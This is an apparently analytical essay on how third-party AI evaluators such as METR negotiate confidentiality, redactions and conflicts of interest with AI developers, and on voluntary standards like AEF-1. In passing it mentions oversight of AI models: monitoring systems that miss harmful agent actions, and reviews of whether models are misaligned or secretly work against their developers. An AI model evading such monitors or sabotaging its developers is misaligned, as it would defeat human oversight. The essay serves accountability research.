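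Some evaluators refuse contracts. FAR.AI says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, and SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate. Neither gives details, so it is unclear how much work they have lost.

FAR.AI also signs NDAs that other evaluators might reject. These often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but it never gives up the right to comment freely on publicly available models. Wrenfield could use the same compromise if Osterly wanted private tests of an early model. The early results would stay secret, and Wrenfield could test the product again once it was on sale to the public.

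The payment schedule can help an evaluator stick to a refusal. Wrenfield asks for half the fee on signing and half when it delivers the tasks, before it publishes any scores. Osterly then can't withhold payment if its model scores badly.

### What Wrenfield tells the public

The contract should include the wording of the first public statement, so that nobody has to negotiate it later. Wrenfield publishes this when it signs on 1 March 2027:

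> An AI developer is paying us $600,000 to build a benchmark of 400 office tasks. We will test its models along with others. The developer will own the tasks and see 280 of them, with solutions; we will withhold the other 120. Our contract prevents us from naming the developer publicly, but that restriction will end by 30 November 2027. The developer cannot veto our results.

The statement mentions "office tasks" because the word "accounting" might reveal the product. Wrenfield can be more specific when it announces the benchmark on 1 September:

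> This benchmark tests accounting. The AI developer that paid for it owns the tasks and holds 280 of them, with solutions. It has agreed not to train models on them. All 40 contributors knew the developer's name before they began. We will publish scores when we can name the developer publicly, by 30 November at the latest.

Osterly launches its product on 14 October. The restriction on its name ends that day, and Wrenfield publishes the scores with a third statement:

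> Osterly paid for this benchmark and has tested two finished models on the 280 tasks it holds. We report scores on those tasks separately from scores on the 120 we withheld. We had to send the withheld tasks to Osterly's computers to test its models, and Osterly has agreed to delete them.

The tasks themselves remain confidential until Wrenfield retires the benchmark.

### Answering "can't reply"

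A public statement can't cover every question. In the FrontierMath discussion, one reader suggested that outsiders ask Epoch directly about hidden arrangements, such as an undisclosed funder, and that Epoch answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". The reader thought other organisations could do the same, but conceded that the method would reveal only the problems people thought to ask about.

Answering "can't reply" may reveal that a benchmark has a hidden funder. Suppose this is true of one of an evaluator's ten benchmarks. If the evaluator answers "no" about the other nine and "can't reply" about that one, everyone will know which benchmark has the hidden funder. If it also answers "can't reply" about three benchmarks without hidden funders, the chance that any given one of the four has a hidden funder is 25%. If it answers "can't reply" about all ten, people learn nothing from the answer.

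METR's confidentiality policy warns staff against confirming that they do not have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". For the same reason, a strict NDA could forbid the answer the reader proposed. METR gives employees standard responses to sensitive questions and tests them with mock questioning when they join.

Wrenfield can solve this by agreeing with Osterly, before signing, on how it will answer questions about the sponsor. If someone asks whether a developer is paying, Wrenfield says yes. If someone asks whether that developer can see the solutions, it says yes, 280 of them. It says "can't reply" only when someone asks for the developer's name, and it gives the date on which it will answer. It has to give the same reply to someone who guesses the wrong company, or people could find the sponsor by elimination.

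### When the evaluator has little bargaining power

A small evaluator may not be able to get these terms. The developer can threaten to hire someone less demanding, and the evaluator may need the money or early access to models. Even METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, has felt this pressure. It let companies leave its 2026 assessment without any public announcement, and it admits that the need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

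Large developers may also negotiate for more control than they say they want. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". The following month, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside them would take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another, which could make a small evaluator more dependent on a single client.

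An evaluator can still quote a company's public promises when negotiating. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. This suggests that evaluators can obtain a right to publish, though METR is better known than most, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on negotiating the agreements for its earlier assessment. A small evaluator might share a lawyer with others or start from terms that others have published.

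Evaluators could weaken a developer's threat to go elsewhere by acting together. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for narrower NDAs, full editorial control, a time limit on redaction, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. If most respected evaluators insisted on such terms, a developer would struggle to find a credible replacement. But the signatories signed as individuals, so their organisations have not promised to refuse worse terms.

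A more compliant evaluator will sometimes take the job. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. The published policies of careful evaluators can at least help readers notice when a competitor's report leaves out the funder or the terms.

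A contract cannot remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Wrenfield is less exposed to this pressure than METR because it can test released models. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

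Weak bargaining power excuses some omissions better than others. Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was paying without any concession from OpenAI. Besiroglu later wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder over what else it could disclose, and a colleague who had not been involved took this to mean that Epoch could have gotten better terms.

An evaluator that can win only a few concessions should start with those that would harm the developer least. Disclosing that the sponsor is "an AI developer" reveals almost nothing about a product, and neither does telling contributors who can see their work. Osterly would find it hard to justify refusing either. The right to publish bad scores may harm a developer considerably, so Wrenfield should expect the most resistance to this term and be ready to lose the commission over it.

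## Reporting what was withheld

An evaluator that failed to win good terms, or signed without thinking about them, can still tell readers how the agreement limited its report. It can state that an agreement exists, who had the power to remove text or block publication, whether they used that power, and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. An invented note on a benchmark score shows how little space this takes:

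> We tested this model under a non-disclosure agreement with its developer. The developer could remove unpublished technical details from this post but could not block its publication. It removed two sentences about how the model works, and our conclusions do not depend on them. We tested four versions of the model and report all four scores below.

The note reveals no test questions or trade secrets. Its sentence about the developer's powers lets readers of an unredacted report tell whether the developer had no objections or had no right to object. If the agreement's existence is itself confidential, the evaluator needs permission to publish the note. It can ask after signing, and the developer would find it hard to explain a refusal.

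METR has published notes of this kind under many different confidentiality terms. Its reports mostly assess dangerous abilities and companies' safeguards, but a benchmark evaluator could use the same wording. Companies give METR only access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter model use, so its reports show how confidentiality affects an evaluator that has no fee to lose.

### OpenAI's right of approval

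*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's first evaluations, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under NDA, in which METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. METR did publish a report on the two models in March 2023, presumably with the companies' permission.

By 2025 METR was adding a "Note on independence" to its reports on OpenAI's models, including the GPT-5 report of August 2025. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR said it had worked under a standard NDA and had received sensitive information, so "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". METR used the same sentence in June 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let METR see that model's raw reasoning during testing.

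Readers can learn from that sentence that OpenAI could have stopped the report, but not what OpenAI wanted changed. For GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the changes in a comment on LessWrong. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

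Sato's list is more useful than a bare assurance because readers can judge how much each item matters. The most serious omission is probably the longer reasoning extracts, which would have let outsiders decide whether they agreed with METR's reading of the model's behaviour, even if METR's conclusion stayed the same. Sato also called the review reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight. This defence is weaker if a company or government later cites the post as outside confirmation that a model is safe.

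### The redaction summary of May 2026

A redaction summary is an evaluator's public statement of whether a company removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR put one at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, then the public report, which the companies could redact but not veto.

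According to the summary, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. It admitted that companies had also removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that the report did not note these removals. The summary therefore means only that METR thought readers could do without the removed material, not that there was little of it. Someone trying to reach an independent conclusion might have disagreed.

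Redaction summaries also don't cover what evaluators choose to leave out. METR dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which a careful editor might have cut anyway. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, a larger loss for readers who want to know which is most careful. A benchmark evaluator could hardly do the same, because benchmarks are meant to compare models.

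### Redactions in a company's own report

METR has also checked the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the report with and without the redactions and judged them justified on balance. In March 2026, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Readers could not see the passages, but they had an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them.

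A company can also keep evidence out of a report from the start, so there is nothing to redact. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of automated research, Anthropic gave it a separate document containing an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. METR used this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report. An evaluator that writes "no redactions" should therefore also say whether it relied on evidence that the company never put in the report.

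METR criticised Anthropic's argument despite its confidentiality obligations. In May 2026 it wrote that it agreed the risk of catastrophe was very low, but that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. With that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It also noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published its original review alongside an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how the company's response had changed the assessment.

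### Anthropic's powers in autumn 2026

METR's terms changed from one report to the next and did not steadily improve. In September 2026 METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic had supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model.

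The following month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. Despite Anthropic's veto power, the published review was harshly critical, calling the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

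Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of the risk report. They told readers that examples missing from the public version had made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can often say, in this way, whether the withheld evidence is better or worse than the published evidence without describing it.

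Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic had announced employee-like access with better terms. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in Japanese, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that six METR staff received this access, along with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the older terms and expected different ones in future.

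The largest redactions came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment and used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data on computing, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores.

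Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material, and it did. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" in reaching them.

METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Other evaluators could include a similar table so that readers can see which steps of an argument they have to take on trust. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret.

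METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped one part of the assessment midway. That part examined how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding. But because METR mentioned the cancelled check, readers know not to take the absence of findings on the subject as a sign that everything was in order.

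| METR report | What the company could do to the text | What METR reported about the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review it before publication | METR removed some details, with no effect on its conclusions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information | The report notes any redaction important to the conclusions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit it | METR signed off on the final text |
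| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact any part or veto the whole | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, where it had the most power, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, where it had less, probably because the November assessment used far more sensitive material. Readers need to know both how much power a company had and what it removed, because neither reliably predicts the other.

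### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an evaluator can add after reading a private document. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga repeated the claim to investors in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from this version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

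The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Two companies could both honestly write "not yet by a factor of 2" even if one was much more likely than the other to have passed two. Suppose one estimates its acceleration at 1.95 and the other at 1.3, each with a standard error of 0.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 43% for the first company and 1% for the second.

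Anthropic had also set itself an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Someone who had read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would have had less reason to suspect that they had crossed it.

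METR corrected the impression without publishing the underlying data, using only a short quotation, one calculated figure and a more accurate phrase. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's reports, so it must have allowed these details. The correction appeared on 5 November, almost three months after the original claim. Brinsa argues that such delays become more serious when each model helps to build the next, because the company's situation may have changed before outsiders learn what it was.

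METR's main finding in November and Anthropic's August statement measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. On those figures, the pace without the additional help from AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so that help multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The calculation leaves out whatever help AI was already giving in the earlier period. The private version of the same report is better evidence against the August wording.

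### Silent withdrawal

METR let companies withdraw from its *Frontier Risk Report* without an announcement at any point before they approved non-public information for publication. This option can distort the published results even if nothing is redacted.

Suppose an evaluator invites eight developers to find out how often their monitoring systems miss harmful actions by their own AI agents. The systems miss 4%, 6%, 9%, 11%, 15%, 22%, 31% and 38% of the actions, an average of 17%. Each developer sees its result in private, and the two with the worst results withdraw. The evaluator then publishes the other six results, which average about 11% and go no higher than 22%. If the acceptable limit is 25%, every company in the report passes, although a quarter of those tested failed. The evaluator could still accurately state in a redaction summary that no company had removed anything from the report.

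Readers would be much better informed if the evaluator also wrote "Eight companies began this assessment and six completed it." They could then work out that the average for all eight lies between 8%, if the missing companies' systems caught everything, and 33%, if they caught nothing. That range is wide, but readers who see only six results don't know they need a range. The evaluator would not have to name the companies that left, but there are so few leading developers that readers might guess which they were, and a company might object to publishing even the number.

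A silent exit can still be worth offering if it persuades companies to take part. Suppose that without it, only the three companies with the best monitoring had joined. The published average would have been 6%, further from the true average than the 11% from six companies. A company with poor results can avoid embarrassment by leaving early or by never joining, and an evaluator that prevents one may push companies towards the other.

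METR offered companies a silent exit to help maintain its working relationships with them, and it acknowledges that the pilot was not "designed to provide robust accountability". That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, when companies did not know what the process would involve, but it would be less convincing for a regular assessment. METR's report names four participants, but because companies could leave silently, readers cannot tell from the report whether a fifth began and left.

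### When silence is informative

Readers can learn something from the absence of a statement only if they had reason to expect one. METR gave them a reason in its November assessment by promising that the table or the text described every redaction important to its conclusions. Where the assessment mentions no redaction, readers can infer that METR did not think anything important was missing.

An evaluator can create the same expectation through habit. Suppose that companies make important redactions in 20% of its reports and that its contracts forbid it to say so. In 95% of its other reports, it states that nothing important is missing. A report without that statement then has an 83% chance of containing an important redaction (0.20 out of 0.24). If the evaluator included the statement in only half of its other reports, the chance would be 33%. Readers can learn from the omission only if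 the evaluator is consistent and they know its past reports well enough to notice.

Conclusions are harder to draw when an evaluator publishes nothing. METR lists no model evaluation reports between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, although it was assessing four companies during part of that time. The list also omits its published summary on Claude Mythos 5.1. Under its confidentiality policy, METR sorts information about its relationships with developers, its non-public access and its funding into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Some of its work may therefore never become public.

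A gap in the list could mean that METR did no tests, that it ran private ones, or that a company blocked a report. The first two are common enough that readers should not assume a model did badly. An evaluator with many clients could report each year how many evaluations it began, how many it published and how many a company stopped. A benchmark evaluator could do the same for the models it tested, so readers would know how many scores a leaderboard was missing.

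### A verdict without the evidence

Brinsa complains that METR's November assessment gave the public "the verdict without the evidence". METR partly agrees, writing that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A reader commenting on the *Frontier Risk Report* had argued more broadly that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

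Without the redacted evidence, readers have a much weaker case to examine. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores suggests that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz infers that METR published the case it was allowed to make and had a stronger one in private. That is plausible, but readers can't confirm it.

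METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. The conclusion therefore depends on judgement as well as facts, and other experts might have judged the same evidence differently. Readers have to trust METR to weigh conflicting signs correctly as well as to report them honestly, whereas a single clear measurement would only require trust in honest reporting.

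Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish "reasoned conclusions". It said the November redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This reason for secrecy is stronger than most, since rivals could use details of how Anthropic trains its models, and their faster progress is one of the dangers METR was investigating. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason applies to every redaction.

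METR justifies accepting the terms by saying that they let it see evidence it could not otherwise have seen and left it free to choose its methods and state its conclusions. Without the terms, an assessment this deep would probably not have happened. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have been the main source of information about their own technology and its risks. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts that they were necessary to get the report.

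That argument is convincing for an assessment that corrects the company's public account, as METR's did. It would be weaker if an evaluator repeatedly endorsed a company's claims and cited evidence that nobody else could see. People usually find a verdict more credible when it goes against the interests of the company that could have suppressed it, but METR's verdict may have both hurt and helped Anthropic. Faster progress is worrying for safety, but it might also appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR's criticism of the redactions is better evidence of its independence, because METR noted that such criticism could affect its future access to companies.

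A second evaluator could also read the withheld evidence under the same restrictions and tell the public whether it agreed with METR, without publishing any of Anthropic's secrets. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full report. An ordinary benchmark score is easier to recheck, so a developer has much less reason to ask the public to rely on one evaluator's word.

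## Voluntary standards for AI evaluators

METR's confidentiality terms varied partly because it negotiated them separately for each assessment. With a common standard, evaluators would not have to negotiate the same terms each time, and readers would know what to expect from a report. AI companies, evaluators and governments have published guidance since August 2025, but nobody has to follow it.

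### Who wrote the rules

METR had no voluntary standard for evaluators when it tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to influence whether the companies released the models. METR therefore asked people not to describe its work as an audit.

The companies set out their own approach in August 2025 through an industry body. They say that outside assessment adds to the work of their internal teams, who assess what a new model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). An outsider can confirm the internal team's claims, test them with an independent method or supply missing expertise. For example, a company whose model scored 70% on a medical benchmark could ask an outsider to rerun the test, write different questions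 or have doctors check the answers.

The company could benefit from all of this without publishing anything. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which seems to let each company decide when it needs one. An evaluator hired on that basis may be free to choose its own method, but it can't start until the company invites it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published the standard AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to the standard.

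Governments have focused on how to evaluate AI rather than on who pays for the evaluations. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which completed its first best practice document in July 2026. Its members called it a network of AI safety institutes until they decided to focus on the science of evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute expects shared practices to make evaluations easier to compare.

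Comparability is a separate problem from independence. Suppose two evaluators with no ties to a developer test its model, and one allows ten attempts at each question while the other allows one. Their scores may differ widely even though neither evaluator is biased. A measurement standard would help readers understand the difference, but a conflict of interest policy would not. If both evaluators followed the same procedure but one depended on the developer for its income, the conflict of interest policy would help instead.

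Members of the network have also discussed a common template for evaluators' reports. AISI notes that a template could be useful, but that it is unclear how flexible it should be because evaluations vary so widely. Even a very flexible template could require evaluators to name the funder and disclose any confidentiality terms, because those apply to every kind of test.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum followed with a letter on 18 September listing the conditions they would need. By the end of the month, OpenAI had published its own principles for third-party assessments.

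Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, shares the Frontier Model Forum's interest in checking claims, but under Apollo's proposal the public would also learn when a claim had failed. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when deciding what to develop.

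### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. It runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Its term for the company under evaluation is the "system provider". Bak-Coleman quotes several of its rules on independence, and Transluce describes another in its own policy:

| Part of AEF-1 | What it requires |
|---|---|
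| 2.2 | The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances |
| 2.3 | The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy |
| 2.4 | The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including shareholdings and current jobs |

Only the first of these prohibits a relationship. An evaluator with a conflict can still comply with part 2.4 if it tells readers about the conflict. Part 2.3 requires a policy that may be stricter, but each evaluator writes its own, so two organisations that follow AEF-1 can treat the same conflict differently.

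Epoch could not have met part 2.4 of the standard in November 2024 while keeping OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret. An evaluator that has publicly adopted the standard therefore has a good reason to reject a clause that requires it to hide its funder.

OpenAI's copy of the FrontierMath solutions could have inflated the company's score without giving Epoch any reason to favour it. An evaluator might therefore honestly list all its own conflicts of interest without mentioning who has the answers. Benchmark evaluators should disclose separately who has access to the tasks.

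The redaction summary in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows what an evaluator that adopts a voluntary standard can report about protected information. An evaluator can disclose the terms of its confidentiality agreement even when they prevent it from disclosing its evidence.

### The first adopters

The AI Evaluator Forum links to work by three early adopters of AEF-1: Transluce's evaluation of how AI models respond to users' mental health problems, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio's published principles. Transluce leads the Forum and METR helped write the standard, so their adoption shows that evaluators can use AEF-1, but not that anyone outside the group that produced it has accepted it.

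Transluce's conflict of interest policy, last updated on 3 November 2026, is stricter than AEF-1 about individuals. Staff, board members and supervised contractors must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation intended to provide public accountability. Transluce then excludes anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, partner or dependant. It may handle other conflicts by giving the person's work extra scrutiny. It discloses funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors and the employees of both alongside its results.

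The policy's definitions determine how much of this funding readers will see. "AI developers" includes affiliated bodies run by substantially the same people, such as the OpenAI Foundation, so a company cannot avoid disclosure by donating through its own charity. A "developer employee", however, is someone the developer employs when the donation is made. If an engineer resigned in March and in April donated the proceeds from selling company shares, Transluce could leave the gift out of its figure for developer employees. An investor who has never worked for the company would not count either, however many shares they owned.

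### The letter on embedded evaluators

The Forum's letter is stricter than its standard on several points. This table compares both with Transluce's policy:

| Subject | AEF-1 | The Forum's letter | Transluce's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None by the company under evaluation | No ownership or governance by leading AI companies | No editorial control by any funder |
| Competitor's money | Disclose a competitor's shareholding | No ownership, and no other significant business with AI companies | Disclose funding from immediate competitors |
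| Staff who also work for the company | Disclose | Disclose and mitigate the conflict | Exclude them from the evaluation |

The letter's condition on other business with AI companies could rule out some benchmark builders. Epoch, for example, would not qualify as an embedded evaluator if its contracts with those companies were "significant", a word the letter does not define. A strict reading would protect independence but exclude people who know how to test models. An evaluator that sells benchmarks could at least publish the share of its income that comes from each company.

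The signatories want narrower NDAs and public release of findings and evidence, subject to a "time-limited redaction process". Companies could remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's contract for the November assessment gave the company a broader right to redact any non-public information.

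The narrower rule might not have made that assessment much more informative, because Anthropic could probably have described much of what it removed as critical intellectual property. The rule would have made more difference to facts that were merely embarrassing, such as a poor result in a staff survey. It would work best if the evaluator or a neutral third party decided whether an interest was critical.

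"Time-limited" could mean that the company has a short time to request redactions, or that the redactions eventually expire. A ten-day review prevents delay but may leave a passage secret for ever. An evaluator could negotiate both limits in one clause:

> Developer may request redactions within ten working days of receiving the draft. Each redaction ends twelve months after publication unless Developer shows that the information is still sensitive.

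The letter's signatories also want embedded evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered access to company boards. A board could then act on findings that are too sensitive to publish, although its members have their own interest in the company's success. The signatories want companies to embed several evaluators and let them publish any disagreements with one another or with the company's staff.

The letter now has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's website. The signatories do not regard voluntary adoption as enough and say that conditions like those in AEF-1 should increasingly be "standardized, codified, and enforced".

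### The dispute over who counts as independent

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations do not meet the letter's demand that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". He describes a pattern in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their donations and have long worried about dangerous AI.

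Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist charity. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that a few of the Forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, are exceptions. He made his map of the connections with extensive help from AI and has invited corrections.

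The map does not show that any of these connections changed a finding. In a young field, many people who understand the technology have worked for one of the few companies that make it, and a former employee may be more critical than an outsider. Bak-Coleman expects such replies and says he objects to the structure, not to individuals. He asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that paid for a supposedly independent assessor of oil companies.

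He also applies a test from METR's conflict of interest policy, which asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. The test is useful, but staff have to guess how the outsider would react. METR could get better evidence by showing the details to a few people with no ties to AI companies or their donors before an assessment begins.

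Some people involved in the Forum responded to the post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a second post about the gaps he found in it. He illustrates them with an invented evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes money from the charity of the company's investor, receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation and hopes to be invited back. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

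Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and he counts about a third as self-citations. The medical journal editors' policy is shorter, at about a page, but AEF-1 also covers evaluators' access to AI systems. Still, AEF-1 could have borrowed answers to some of the problems below from the policies of medical and scientific journals.

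### Past jobs and job offers

AEF-1's checklist asks whether the evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left such a company last week or starts there next month can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, covers the 48 months before submission.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

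- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No".
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His earlier job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the company's safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o.

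None of these examples shows that anyone broke AEF-1's employment rule or altered a result. For the job talks, Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers more than the checklist required. The fault is in the question, and a better one would be easy to write:

> In the past 48 months, has anyone working on this evaluation been employed or paid by the developer or a direct competitor, or discussed a future job with either?

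Suppose an evaluator sends five people to assess a developer. One left the developer three months ago, another finished consulting for it last year, and a third has a job offer from it. The team would report no conflicts under AEF-1's question and three under the revised one.

Disclosing a past job is usually enough, since readers can consider how long ago it ended and what the person did. But nobody should assess their own earlier work. Hewitt had consulted on persuasion, and the later report was about mental health, so disclosure would probably have been enough.

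Evaluators should forbid staff to discuss jobs with the developer until the report is published, and should reassign anyone who wants to have those discussions sooner. If someone earning $150,000 is offered four times as much during an evaluation, as in Bak-Coleman's invented example, the new job pays an extra $450,000 a year, and readers cannot tell how much the offer affected the person's judgement. Taking the person off the project after the offer would remove the conflict, but it would be more disruptive than a ban and could be a serious loss to a small team.

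### Competitors' stakes

AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It does not expressly forbid control by a rival, so OpenAI could control an evaluator assessing Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaking that rule. Another part of the standard would require the evaluator to disclose the rival's shareholding.

Bak-Coleman cites a real case that is less extreme. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. The announcements do not specify whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman does not claim it does. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it.

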